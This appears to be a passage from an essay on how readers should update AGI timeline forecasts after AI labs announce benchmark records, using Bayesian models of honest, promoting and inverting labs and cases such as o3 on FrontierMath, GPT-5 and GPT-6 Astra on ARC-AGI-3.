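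This reversal depends on two assumptions:

- The lab calls moderate results breakthroughs.
- It seldom announces a real breakthrough without an independent check.

Let m be the probability that the lab relabels a moderate result, and u the probability that it announces a real breakthrough unchecked. Weak results never pass for breakthroughs, and relabelled ones never get a check. An unchecked "breakthrough" then has probability 0.7u + 0.2m on the fast path and 0.1u + 0.6m on the slow path. The reader should reverse the update exactly when

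u < ⅔m.

| Moderate results relabelled (m) | Real breakthroughs unchecked (u) | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the fast path | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Never | 0.33 | 0.18 | 25.1 years |
| Always | Half the time | 0.85 | 0.36 | 15.8 years |
| Always | 90% of the time | 1.20 | 0.45 | 12.5 years |
| Half the time | Half the time | 1.29 | 0.46 | 12.0 years |

If the lab often announces real breakthroughs without an outside check, the reversal disappears, even for a reader who is certain that the lab relabels every moderate result as a breakthrough. The reversal requires the reader both to suspect exaggeration and to have a good reason to expect that a real breakthrough would be checked. To judge how likely a check is, the reader could count how many of the lab's earlier results that held up had an outside check when the lab announced them.

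Timing matters because checks take time. On the day of the announcement, perhaps 90% of real breakthroughs are still unchecked, so a reader who assumes that the lab relabels every moderate result should raise their credence in a breakthrough to 0.45. If only 30% would still be unchecked a month later, and no check has appeared by then, the same reader's credence should be 0.30. An immediate reversal is therefore harder to justify than a gradual one.

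A missing check can turn even a promoting source's announcement into bad news. Suppose the lab calls every result a breakthrough, including weak ones. The word "breakthrough" then carries no information, and the reader learns only from whether there is a check. If half of real breakthroughs have one, an unchecked announcement has probability 0.65 on the fast path and 0.95 on the slow path, and belief in the fast path falls to 0.31. Promotion alone could never cause this reversal. It happens because a check is more likely on the fast path, so its absence favours the slow one, even if the reader doesn't think the lab is an inverting source.

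### The best of many attempts

Labs can also choose which true results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents this on Chatbot Arena, a website that scores AI models by having people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In the period studied, the site let a small group of preferred companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon were among those that benefited most.

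The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, even if every score is an honest measurement. In the paper's simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the site's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its contests. If the versions' scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points implies a standard deviation of about 65. The researchers also entered several private versions on the real site and found that this could raise a ranking even when the underlying models were identical.

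These findings describe the site's rules as of April 2025. A reader judging a newer score would need to know how many private tests the lab ran before publishing it. Disclosure theory doesn't solve this problem, because readers can't draw conclusions from missing scores if they don't know the tests took place.

Suppose each version of a model sets a record with probability 0.3 on the fast path and 0.1 on the slow path, independently of the others. If the lab tested one version, the announcement of a record has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises belief in the fast path from 0.40 to 0.67. If the lab tested ten, at least one sets a record with probability 0.97 on the fast path and 0.65 on the slow path, so the ratio is 1.49 and belief rises only to 0.50.

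More attempts therefore make a record less impressive, but they don't make it evidence for the slow path. They also make a failure much more informative. If a reader learns that a lab tested ten versions and none set a record, the ratio is 0.08 and belief falls to 0.05, compared with 0.34 after a single failed attempt.

Selective testing can reverse the update if labs test more when progress is slow. Suppose a lab on the fast path is confident enough to test one version, while a lab on the slow path tests ten in the hope of a lucky score. A record then has probability 0.3 on the fast path and 0.65 on the slow path, so seeing one lowers a reader's belief in the fast path from 0.40 to 0.23. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives readers good reason to discount a top score, but it describes private testing by some of the largest AI companies, which doesn't suggest that only struggling labs do it.

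## The priors under which a benchmark announcement lengthens an AGI timeline

Most readers of a benchmark announcement don't know whether the lab is honest, announces records regardless of what its models can do, or mostly announces them when it has nothing better to show. A reader who assigns a probability to each possibility can still work out which way the announcement should move their forecast, and roughly how far.

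### Four kinds of lab

Let X be the proposition that the lab's model has become better at a wide range of work, not only at the benchmark's tasks. By announcing a record, the lab in effect asserts X. Suppose X has probability 0.6 on the fast path and 0.2 on the slow path. (These numbers are invented, as are all others below that don't come from a named work.) The reader divides their belief among four kinds of lab, with weights that add up to 1.

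| Kind of lab | Weight | Chance of announcing if X is true | Chance of announcing if X is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and competent | s | 1 | 0 |
| Poor at measuring | u | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Promoting | p | 1 | 1 |
| Inverting | k | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A lab that is poor at measuring may be perfectly honest, so the table keeps competence and honesty apart. Averaging over the four kinds gives

P(announcement | X) = s + 0.5u + p + 0.2k

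P(announcement | not X) = 0.5u + p + 0.9k.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves s − 0.7k. The announcement therefore lowers the reader's belief in X exactly when

0.7k > s.

Since X is more likely on the fast path, belief in the fast path falls under the same condition as belief in X. As before, guessing and promotion (u and p) affect only the size of the update. The update reverses only if the reader thinks the lab is at least 1.43 times as likely to be inverting as to be honest and competent.

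### Three readers

| Reader | s | u | p | k | Likelihood ratio | Fast path | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truster | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.70 | 0.50 to 0.63 | 10.9 to 8.1 years |
| Discounting skeptic | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.04 | 0.20 to 0.21 | 24.0 to 23.7 years |
| Reversing skeptic | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.20 to 0.18 | 24.0 to 25.3 years |

The two skeptics start with the same forecast, and neither gives the lab much chance of being honest and competent. The discounting skeptic thinks the lab is probably a promoter, so they learn almost nothing from the announcement. The reversing skeptic thinks the lab is as likely as not to be an inverter, so the announcement lowers their belief in X itself from 0.28 to 0.21. To reverse the update as well, the discounting skeptic would have to raise k from 0.10 to above 0.21 without lowering s.

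A run of announcements can turn the discounting skeptic into a reversing one without any new information about the lab. The skeptic starts with a probability of only 0.28 for X, and so expects that an honest lab would seldom have a record to announce, while an inverting lab would announce one about 70% of the time. After one announcement, the skeptic's probability that the lab is honest drops from 0.15 to 0.06, and the probability that it is inverting stays close to 0.10.

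Suppose the lab then announces a second record on a different benchmark. This reader's belief in the fast path falls from 0.207 to 0.203, assuming that the lab's kind is fixed, each gain has the same link to the two paths, and nobody checks the scores. It drops just below its starting value of 0.20 after a third announcement and reaches 0.197 after a fourth. If the only unreliable sources were randomising ones, falling trust could only undo what earlier claims had added. A small chance of inversion is enough to make the reader's timeline longer than it was at the start, though only by about two months in this case.

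### How far one announcement can move a forecast

An announcement affects these readers' forecasts only through X, so it can't move them further than learning for certain whether X is true. Learning that X is true would give a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and learning that it is false would give 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The ratio for an announcement therefore lies between 0.5 and 3, whatever the weights. A reader who starts at 0.20 ends up between 0.11 (a median of 28.9 years) and 0.43 (a median of 13.1 years).

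The table shows what different weights do to a reader who starts at 0.20 with a median of 24.0 years.

| s | u | p | k | 0.7k | Likelihood ratio | Median afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 27.5 years |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 25.3 years |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.96 | 24.4 years |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 24.2 years |
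| 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 24.0 years |

Even a reader who is certain that the lab inverts adds only three and a half years to their timeline. In the fourth row, a reader who thinks the lab is almost certainly a promoter can still lengthen their timeline if they think honesty is even less likely than inversion, but the change is too small to matter. In the last row, the reader puts half the probability on inversion, but enough on honesty to cancel the effect of inversion.

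The result also depends on how strongly the inverting lab inverts. If it announced 70% of real gains instead of 20%, the reversal condition would become 0.2k > s. The reversing skeptic, with k = 0.50 and s = 0.10, would then be exactly on the boundary and wouldn't change their forecast.

The limits of 0.5 and 3 depend on how strongly the benchmark is linked to AGI, and a weaker link brings them closer together. If X had probability 0.3 on the fast path and 0.2 on the slow path, the ratio would lie between 0.875 and 1.5, and the reversing skeptic's median would move only from 24.0 to 24.3 years. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the limits would be 0.11 and 9, and the median would move to 26.4 years. So a skeptic who thinks benchmarks have little to do with AGI should barely change their timeline in either direction after a record, unless they think the announcement is connected to the path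 in some other way.

The model assumes that the lab's kind is independent of the path, but the two could be connected. If slow progress makes labs less honest, as in an earlier example, the announcement is evidence about the path even for someone who ignores the score, and the limits no longer apply.

### Why a lab might invert

The inverting lab announces a record 90% of the time when it has made no real gain, and keeps quiet 80% of the time when it has made one. A motive for reversal has to explain both habits. A lab with a reason to exaggerate weak results but not to hide strong ones is a promoter, and one that only hides strong results is secretive.

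Money is the most obvious motive, since a lab may need investors most when its progress stalls. Anthropic's finances give this some support. The company filed a prospectus with US regulators in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) quotes its disclosure that models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue. A lab that stopped producing better models could therefore lose much of its income quickly. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) gives the analyst Henry Blodget's estimate that Anthropic's monthly revenue growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September, just before the sale.

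OpenAI was under pressure too. It cut the target for its autumn funding round from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion as investors worried about the cost of AI infrastructure, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) cites a report that the company would use up $45 billion in cash that year and another $40 billion in 2027.

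These figures show that labs need money, but not that they need it more when their models stop improving. Revenue can slow for other reasons, such as the competition and seasonal lull mentioned by The Irish Times. Anthropic also had plenty of cash when its growth slowed. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total it had raised at $141 billion, with $131 billion still in hand. Anthropic then raised a record $81.3 billion from the share sale (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

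The largest costs also continue whether or not research goes well. Anthropic's amended prospectus listed $895 billion in commitments up to 2045, with nearly $450 billion due by the end of 2030, according to Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). A company with commitments this large has a reason to promote itself to investors in either case, and a real breakthrough would be the best news it could give them.

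The prospectus also provides a small test of how a lab discloses bad news. The first version left out third-quarter results in places. Marcus (2026) treated the gap as suspicious in *What Anthropic left out of their draft S-1*, quoting the Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog fails to bark. Mowshowitz disagreed that Anthropic was hiding the results, because it had filed only 26 days after the quarter ended, too soon to have full accounts ready. The amended version supplied the figures a week later, and growth over the quarter had fallen from 145% to 45%, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

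Suspicion about the gap was therefore reasonable as a guess about growth, but the company published the disappointing numbers before it sold any shares. This is only weak evidence about benchmark announcements, because the rules for selling shares leave a company much less choice about what to disclose than it has when it publicises a test score.

A second possible motive is to keep real advances for internal use. Mowshowitz describes the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company relies on its own technology to produce future models. If a powerful model is worth more for research than as a product, a lab might prefer not to alert its rivals to it. Safety concerns could also lead a lab to hold a model back. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise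 on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, after the share sale, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment.

However, a lab can hold a model back and still discuss it publicly. Anthropic restricted access to some of its strongest models through a programme called Glasswing, which it publicised. The blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) describes the company's announcement that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. Long delays would also be expensive for a company that earns most of its revenue from its newest models.

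In any case, secrecy would explain only why the inverting lab stays silent about real gains, and that silence doesn't make false claims any more likely. If the reversing skeptic replaces the inverting lab with one that announces a record 20% of the time whether or not X is true, an announcement raises their belief in the fast path from 0.20 to 0.21.

Labs might also tune their models to the test when general progress is slow. A lab that did this could report its score accurately and still be wrong about X, since the gain wouldn't carry over to other work. The clearest known case is Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said its "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. The team had used different models for different benchmarks. Small (2026) reports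 in *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'* that the model flopped and that Mark Zuckerberg then sidelined the group that built it, by LeCun's account.

Here inflated scores and a disappointing model did go together. LeCun was leaving after a falling-out and starting his own company, so he had reasons to criticise Meta, but others had made the same accusation almost as soon as the model came out. But one exposed case doesn't show how often successful labs do the same thing, because people look harder for tricks when a model disappoints them. In one simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one by privately testing many versions while the stronger one enters only one. The stronger lab could do the same, and would have little reason not to.

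Tuning also doesn't explain why a lab would keep quiet about a real gain. If a lab announces 90% of the time when it has only a tuned score and 95% of the time when it has a general improvement, its announcements are still slight evidence for X. Trouble at one lab doesn't imply slow progress in the field either. A lab that is falling behind because its rivals are improving quickly has the same reason to tune, and that situation may well be more common on the fast path.

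Inversion is most plausible when these motives combine. A lab might use its real advances internally and publicize benchmark results only when it has none. Or, without hiding anything, it might lead with scientific results and new customers when it has them, and with a benchmark record when it doesn't. A reader who gives the second possibility a lot of weight can check what else the lab announced. But labs usually publish benchmark scores with any major release, so a record by itself doesn't show that the lab had nothing better. The evidence fits promotion much better than inversion, and a reader who sets k at 0.50 needs specific knowledge about the lab to justify that.

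### Testing a reversal against silence

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives a name to the earlier rule that the possible posteriors must average out to the prior. His example of people breaking it is the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee criticised. Accusers took a woman's flight as proof of guilt, but if she stayed, they said the devil had stopped her from escaping. Spee had heard many accused women's confessions, so he could see that every response led to the same verdict. Someone who followed only one trial would have heard just one of the two arguments, and might have found it convincing.

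A skeptic of AI labs can make the same mistake. They might call a record a publicity stunt by a lab in trouble, and later say that months without a record show the lab is stuck. Each remark sounds reasonable alone, but if an announcement lowers the skeptic's belief in the fast path, the absence of one must raise that belief.

| Reader | Chance of an announcement | Fast path if announced | Fast path if not | Median if not |
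|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truster | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 15.6 years |
| Discounting skeptic | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 25.1 years |
| Reversing skeptic | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 20.8 years |

The reversing skeptic gives silence a probability of 0.35 on the fast path and 0.25 on the slow path, so if the lab stays quiet, their probability of the fast path must rise from 0.20 to 0.26. Silence shortens their forecast by more than three years, while announcing a record lengthens it by little more than one. Silence should move them more because they thought an announcement was likely. It also narrows the gap between this reader and the truster from 30 percentage points to about 10.

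The chance of an announcement also limits how far it can lower a reader's belief in the fast path, so readers can't keep making large updates in the same direction on news they were nearly sure would come. Suppose a reader gives the fast path a probability of 0.20, thinks a lab is 95% likely to announce some record in the next six months, and says that this would lower their belief to 0.15. Their average belief across the two outcomes must equal 0.20, so silence would have to raise it to 1.15, which is impossible. Even if silence would make them certain of the fast path, an announcement could lower their belief only to about 0.16. If silence would raise it to a more sensible 0.26, the announcement should leave it at about 0.197.

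But the test has to include every outcome the reader distinguishes. A reader might assign a 60% chance to an unchecked record, 30% to no record and 10% to an independently checked record. They could lower their belief to 0.15 after an unchecked record, stay at 0.20 after no record and rise to 0.50 after a checked one, since the average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is the 0.20 they started with. This reader doesn't need to treat silence as good news, but they must be willing to name some outcome that would raise their belief.

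### Asking for the forecasts in advance

After an announcement, a reader can easily persuade themselves that they would have treated silence differently. Yudkowsky gives this as the reason that scientists write down their predictions first. A researcher who wants to know whether a skeptic really reverses could ask them the following, before anybody knows whether the lab will announce anything:

1. What is the probability that AGI arrives within ten years?
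2. What is the probability that this lab announces a score above a stated threshold, on a named benchmark, by a stated date?
3. If it does, what will your answer to the first question be?
4. If it doesn't, what will it be?

The second question needs a precise threshold and date, because otherwise a reader can decide afterwards that a disappointing record didn't count. The forecasts should also be probabilities rather than medians, because even a perfect Bayesian's possible updated medians don't have to average to the original median. The truster's original median is 10.9 years, but the two possible updated medians, 8.1 and 15.6 years, have a weighted average of 11.8 years.

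The reversing skeptic would answer 30% to the first question and 73% to the second, then 29% if the lab makes the announcement and 34% if it doesn't. Many people round their forecasts to the nearest 5%, which would hide the one-point fall. The researcher can get a clearer answer by working backwards from the forecasts to the announcement probabilities they imply, which in the two-path example are 0.65 on the fast path and 0.75 on the slow path. The researcher can then ask the skeptic directly how likely the announcement is on each path. A skeptic who says that a lab would announce a record 90% of the time on either path doesn't have the beliefs that reversal requires, whatever they said about their forecast. As with the climate scientists, it would also help to ask what the lab would do with and without a real gain.

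Forecasters have used similar questions on a larger scale. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with "conditional trees", sets of questions about nearer events that might change people's minds about a distant one, in this case whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It asked eight superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, what they would believe about extinction after each possible answer. On average, the questions from the trees that would be settled by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. With only eight forecasters, that number is very uncertain, but the method would suit benchmark announcements. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), Metaculus invites the public to answer some of the same questions in pairs, with one forecast assuming an event happens and one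 assuming it doesn't.

Single events seem to resolve little of the disagreement in these studies. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes two groups whose median pair differed by 22.7 percentage points on the risk of an AI catastrophe. One of the best questions the project found was expected to close that gap by only about 1.2 points once its answer was known in 2030. A reader who makes a large update on one benchmark record, in either direction, therefore seems to be giving it more weight than forecasters gave to questions chosen for being informative.

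Two people who disagree about a lab could learn more by filling in the same table than by comparing their conditional forecasts. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests something similar, in which one person puts their own probabilities into another's model. The truster and the reversing skeptic could each write down the four weights and the chance that each kind of lab makes an announcement. They might find that they agree about how inverting labs behave and disagree only about whether this lab is one. Or the skeptic might notice that they expect an inverting lab to announce real gains too.

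## How skeptics of short timelines have responded to lab announcements

Skeptics don't publish the weights they give to different kinds of lab, but they often write about an announcement within hours, and their responses give some evidence of how they updated. A skeptic can discount a record score, reverse the update, or deny that the benchmark bears on AGI, in which case even an accurate score is no evidence about timelines.

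OpenAI's launches of o3, GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, between December 2024 and September 2026, all led to disputes. Critics discounted OpenAI's claims or denied that its benchmarks measured progress towards AGI, but none of the critics described here clearly updated in the reverse direction. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, responded to all three launches, so his views are the easiest to follow over time.

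### o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI. The previous best was 2.0%, according to an OpenAI marketing chart reproduced by The Decoder.

OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark, but Epoch AI acknowledged this only in a footnote to a late revision of its paper. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see the problems and solutions, apart from a holdout set kept for independent checks. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure (Fortune, 2025). In a reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, he added that OpenAI had verbally agreed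 not to train on the problems.

In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, Romer quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, saying that Epoch had not yet verified OpenAI's claim of a 25% score. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user named bruce cites other posts by Glazer to point out that the holdout set did not exist yet and that some of the problems were closer to a school olympiad than to research. Readers therefore had only OpenAI's word for the score and a verbal promise about how it had trained the model.

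The day after the demonstration, Marcus called it impressive in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo*, but wrote that people shouldn't take demos seriously until outsiders had tested the product. A month later, once the funding was public, he told Fortune that the presentation had been "manipulative and disgraceful". This accused the presenters of dishonesty rather than incompetence, but dishonest presenters might make impressive claims whether or not they are true, rather than mainly when they are false. Marcus didn't say that the score made him think progress was slower.

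The economist Paul Romer went further and wrote of the "collapse" of FrontierMath itself. His complaint is a good reason to discount OpenAI's scores on the benchmark, but a much weaker reason to discount another lab's, because only OpenAI had seen the problems.

In April 2025, o3 scored about 10% on an independent test, Dataconomy (2025) reported. The two tests were four months apart and may have used different model versions, amounts of computing power or problems. Even so, the lower score was five times the previous best. If it is right, OpenAI claimed far more than others could confirm, but it also had a real advance to announce. An inverting lab would mostly have kept quiet about such an advance, so the test should have made a reader who suspected OpenAI of inversion less suspicious of that and more suspicious of exaggeration.

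The benchmark also had faults unrelated to OpenAI's access, and in June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A wrong answer key usually lowers the score of a model that hasn't seen the key, so such errors would not explain an inflated score. It would be more suspicious if a model often matched the wrong answers than if it missed them.

### A demonstration that others could not readily repeat

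OpenAI's December presentation also included a high score on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. In April 2025, after others had trouble reproducing the result, Marcus wrote in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate* that his trust in OpenAI had never been high and was now "extremely low".

Extremely low trust is where one would look for a reversal, but in the same post Marcus wrote that "we don’t really know how good o3 is or isn’t". That is what someone would say if their likelihood ratio were close to 1. Someone who treated OpenAI as an inverting source would have concluded that o3 was probably worse than they had thought before the demonstration.

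Marcus came closer to a reversed update when he added that AI companies were starting to look like "over-promisers scrambling to make things look better than they really are". That could justify a reversal if he meant that labs scramble because their progress has stalled, but he may have meant only that they were in a hurry to impress. He was also responding to a failed replication and to reports that Meta had manipulated its own benchmark results. This ordinary bad news about the models could leave someone more skeptical overall even if the demonstration itself had made them less skeptical.

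### The disappointment over GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people became more doubtful about AI progress. Gary Marcus wrote that expectations had been so high that a huge number of people saw the model as a major letdown. Their reaction resembles that of a reader who lowers their belief in short timelines because they expected a better result.

Distrust of OpenAI played little part in this response, however, because people could use the model themselves. Within hours, they were posting its mistakes, and some had found benchmarks on which it did badly. Marcus wrote that he would have been impressed if the model had gone a week without people finding lots of ridiculous errors. He therefore named an outcome that would have made him less skeptical, although he did so after the fact.

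Disappointment like this should affect enthusiasts more than skeptics. Suppose the probability of a flawed GPT-5 was 0.2 on the fast path and 0.8 on the slow path. (These numbers are invented, as are the others below that don't come from a named work.) An enthusiast who gave the fast path a probability of 0.50 would fall to 0.20, and their median would move from 10.9 to 24.0 years. A skeptic at 0.20 would fall to 0.06, and their median would move from 24.0 to 31.7 years. Both forecasts lengthen, but the gap between them shrinks from 13 years to less than 8, as tends to happen when both readers can see the disappointment for themselves.

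### GPT-6 Astra and its two scores

The dispute over GPT-6 Astra was different because an outside organisation ran the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. When Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* described the benchmark, no leading model had reached 1%. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two best scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

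The scores came from different harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the test. With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With the Provider Adapter, it can also use its developer's memory tools, which allow Astra to keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations. OpenAI had argued for these two features five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done badly.

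The harness made a large difference. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points above its best Standard score. The most widely shared comparison, which TNW itself had printed, gave Astra 99.9% and Sol 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also points out that this comparison mixed the two harnesses.

But the article's title goes too far. The score on the Standard harness alone rose eightfold, from 7.8% to 62.7%, and a change of harness can't explain that. A skeptic who rejects the 99.9% score still has to account for this increase.

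Since ARC Prize produced both scores, a reader who distrusts OpenAI has no reason to reverse the update unless they also distrust ARC Prize. One commenter under Marcus's post found it curious that ARC Prize had praise ready on launch day for a second time, and OpenAI's announcement quoted ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt. Yet ARC Prize published the less flattering score alongside the better one and wrote that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. An organisation that only wanted to help OpenAI would probably have left out the less flattering score or the disclaimer.

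Marcus accepted the result, writing on launch day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that multiple reports suggested "a genuine advance". He also complained that enthusiasts had received early access while skeptics hadn't, and predicted that the initial enthusiasm would fade, as it often had before. He discounted the evidence and gave a sensible reason for doing so.

ARC Prize observed Astra writing compact symbolic descriptions of each game. Marcus, who has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, called this "extraordinarily vindicating". Nine months earlier, in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he had argued that large language models would probably never deliver the revolution their developers promised, though AGI might. If he thinks symbolic models are a large part of what was missing, Astra should shorten his timeline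 more than that of a skeptic who has no such theory. He gave no dates, so nobody can tell whether it did.

### Figures that changed after publication

OpenAI's own figures for Astra gave skeptics better grounds for distrust. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post and found that several numbers had changed, some more than once.

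| Figure | First version, 3 September | Later that day | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (cybersecurity), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

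The second version doubled Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics, from 9.8 to 19.6 points. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes so that users could compare models properly, but the rival's score had dropped by nearly ten points. The company first said it took down the original post because of a software bug, then because of an internet outage, and then said it couldn't disclose the reason.

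Not every change helped Astra, though. The new ExploitBench figure made the older model look better, and OpenAI restored both hallucination rates within about a day. This looks like haste mixed with promotion, and it doesn't suggest that OpenAI publishes good scores because its models are getting worse.

The ARC-AGI-3 figure has a more innocent explanation. A draft that OpenAI gave journalists listed 98.6%, and the published post raised it to 99.9%. ARC Prize's results for the adapter include both numbers, 98.6% at Astra's "max" reasoning setting and 99.9% at "high". OpenAI seems to have switched to the best of six settings. The six scores range only from 96.7% to 99.9%, so the choice of setting makes little difference, much less than the choice of harness.

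Outside tests partly supported OpenAI's other claims. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis also found fewer hallucinations in Astra than in Sol, but at rates of 51% and 92%, compared with OpenAI's 4.2% and 12.2%. Astra scored 61 on the firm's general index, the same as Sol. A model can improve enormously at unfamiliar games and mathematics without improving its average on other tasks, so these findings do not necessarily "contradict" OpenAI's results, as Live Science says they do. The flat index still gives even readers who believe every score in the announcement a reason to doubt that Astra improved across a wide range of work.

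Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that the launch materials didn't include a score for GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. A reader who expected that OpenAI would publish a good score if it had one could count the omission as bad news. That suspicion has some support, since Live Science reports that Astra ranked lower than Sol had on Artificial Analysis's version of the test. But the Tech Trenches article says the missing score doesn't disprove AGI, and although it asks why OpenAI omitted the score, it draws no conclusion about timelines.

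High scores can also make later disappointment more likely. The Algorithmic Bridge called Astra "too good" and asked what it would have to do in the real world to match its results on paper. A reader who thinks this way should shorten their timeline when the scores appear and lengthen it again if no matching real-world results follow. The lengthening would be a response to the missing results, not a reversal of the update on the scores.

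### Denying that the benchmark bears on AGI

Many of the strongest responses to Astra concerned the claim that AGI had already arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch that people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived. Marcus replied that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, and that Astra met only one or two of the ten points in Marcus's own definition, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. A person can reject Huang's claim and still think that AGI is closer than it seemed in August.

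Marcus and two colleagues had earlier made a more general objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, their response to an essay in *Nature*. They argued that claims of AGI's arrival confuse high scores on benchmarks, which are often gameable, with flexibility in the real world. Taken literally, this would make even a perfectly honest record nearly worthless as evidence about AGI. Marcus hasn't gone that far in practice, since he called Astra's ARC-AGI result great and impressive while denying that it proved AGI.

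A skeptic can consistently cite a low score on ARC-AGI-3 as evidence that AI isn't AGI and deny that a high score shows that it is. Suppose the skeptic gives a new model a probability of 0.05 of being AGI, and thinks that a real AGI would pass the test with probability 0.95 and a lesser system with probability 0.5. A failure lowers the 0.05 to 0.005, while a pass raises it only to 0.09. The skeptic can't say that a pass is no evidence, though, and if they had thought that a lesser system would pass with probability 0.05, a pass would have to raise their belief to 0.50.

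It therefore matters whether people said beforehand how much a pass would mean. ARC Prize did so when it launched ARC-AGI-3, warning that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

Marcus has also committed himself in advance. In December 2024, he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet about AI's ability to do ten tasks by the end of 2027. The list, which gleem reproduces in *On Progress Toward AGI*, ranges from following the plot of a new film to making Nobel-quality discoveries. One task is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. ARC-AGI-3 tests something similar on a much smaller scale, and on the day of the launch Marcus wrote that he would like to see whether Astra could make progress on any of the ten. He would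 find it hard to dismiss a success on one of them as irrelevant, because he helped choose them.

### Why a later median doesn't show a reversal

Public forecasts may be a better place than blog posts to look for reversals, because they come with dates. In November 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first "weakly general AI" was November 2027. Labs announced many new models over the next eight months, and by July 2026 the median had moved later, to August 2028.

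Most of that shift could come from the passing of time. The median was 24 months away in November 2025 and 25 months away in July 2026. People who think an event has the same chance of happening every month will always say it is equally far off, so eight months without the event move their forecast date back by eight months.

People who are unsure about the rate should postpone their forecast date faster. In the running example, a reader gives the fast path a probability of 0.20. After eight months in which they see no announcements and learn only that AGI hasn't arrived, they lower that probability to 0.19, and their median date moves about 17 months later.

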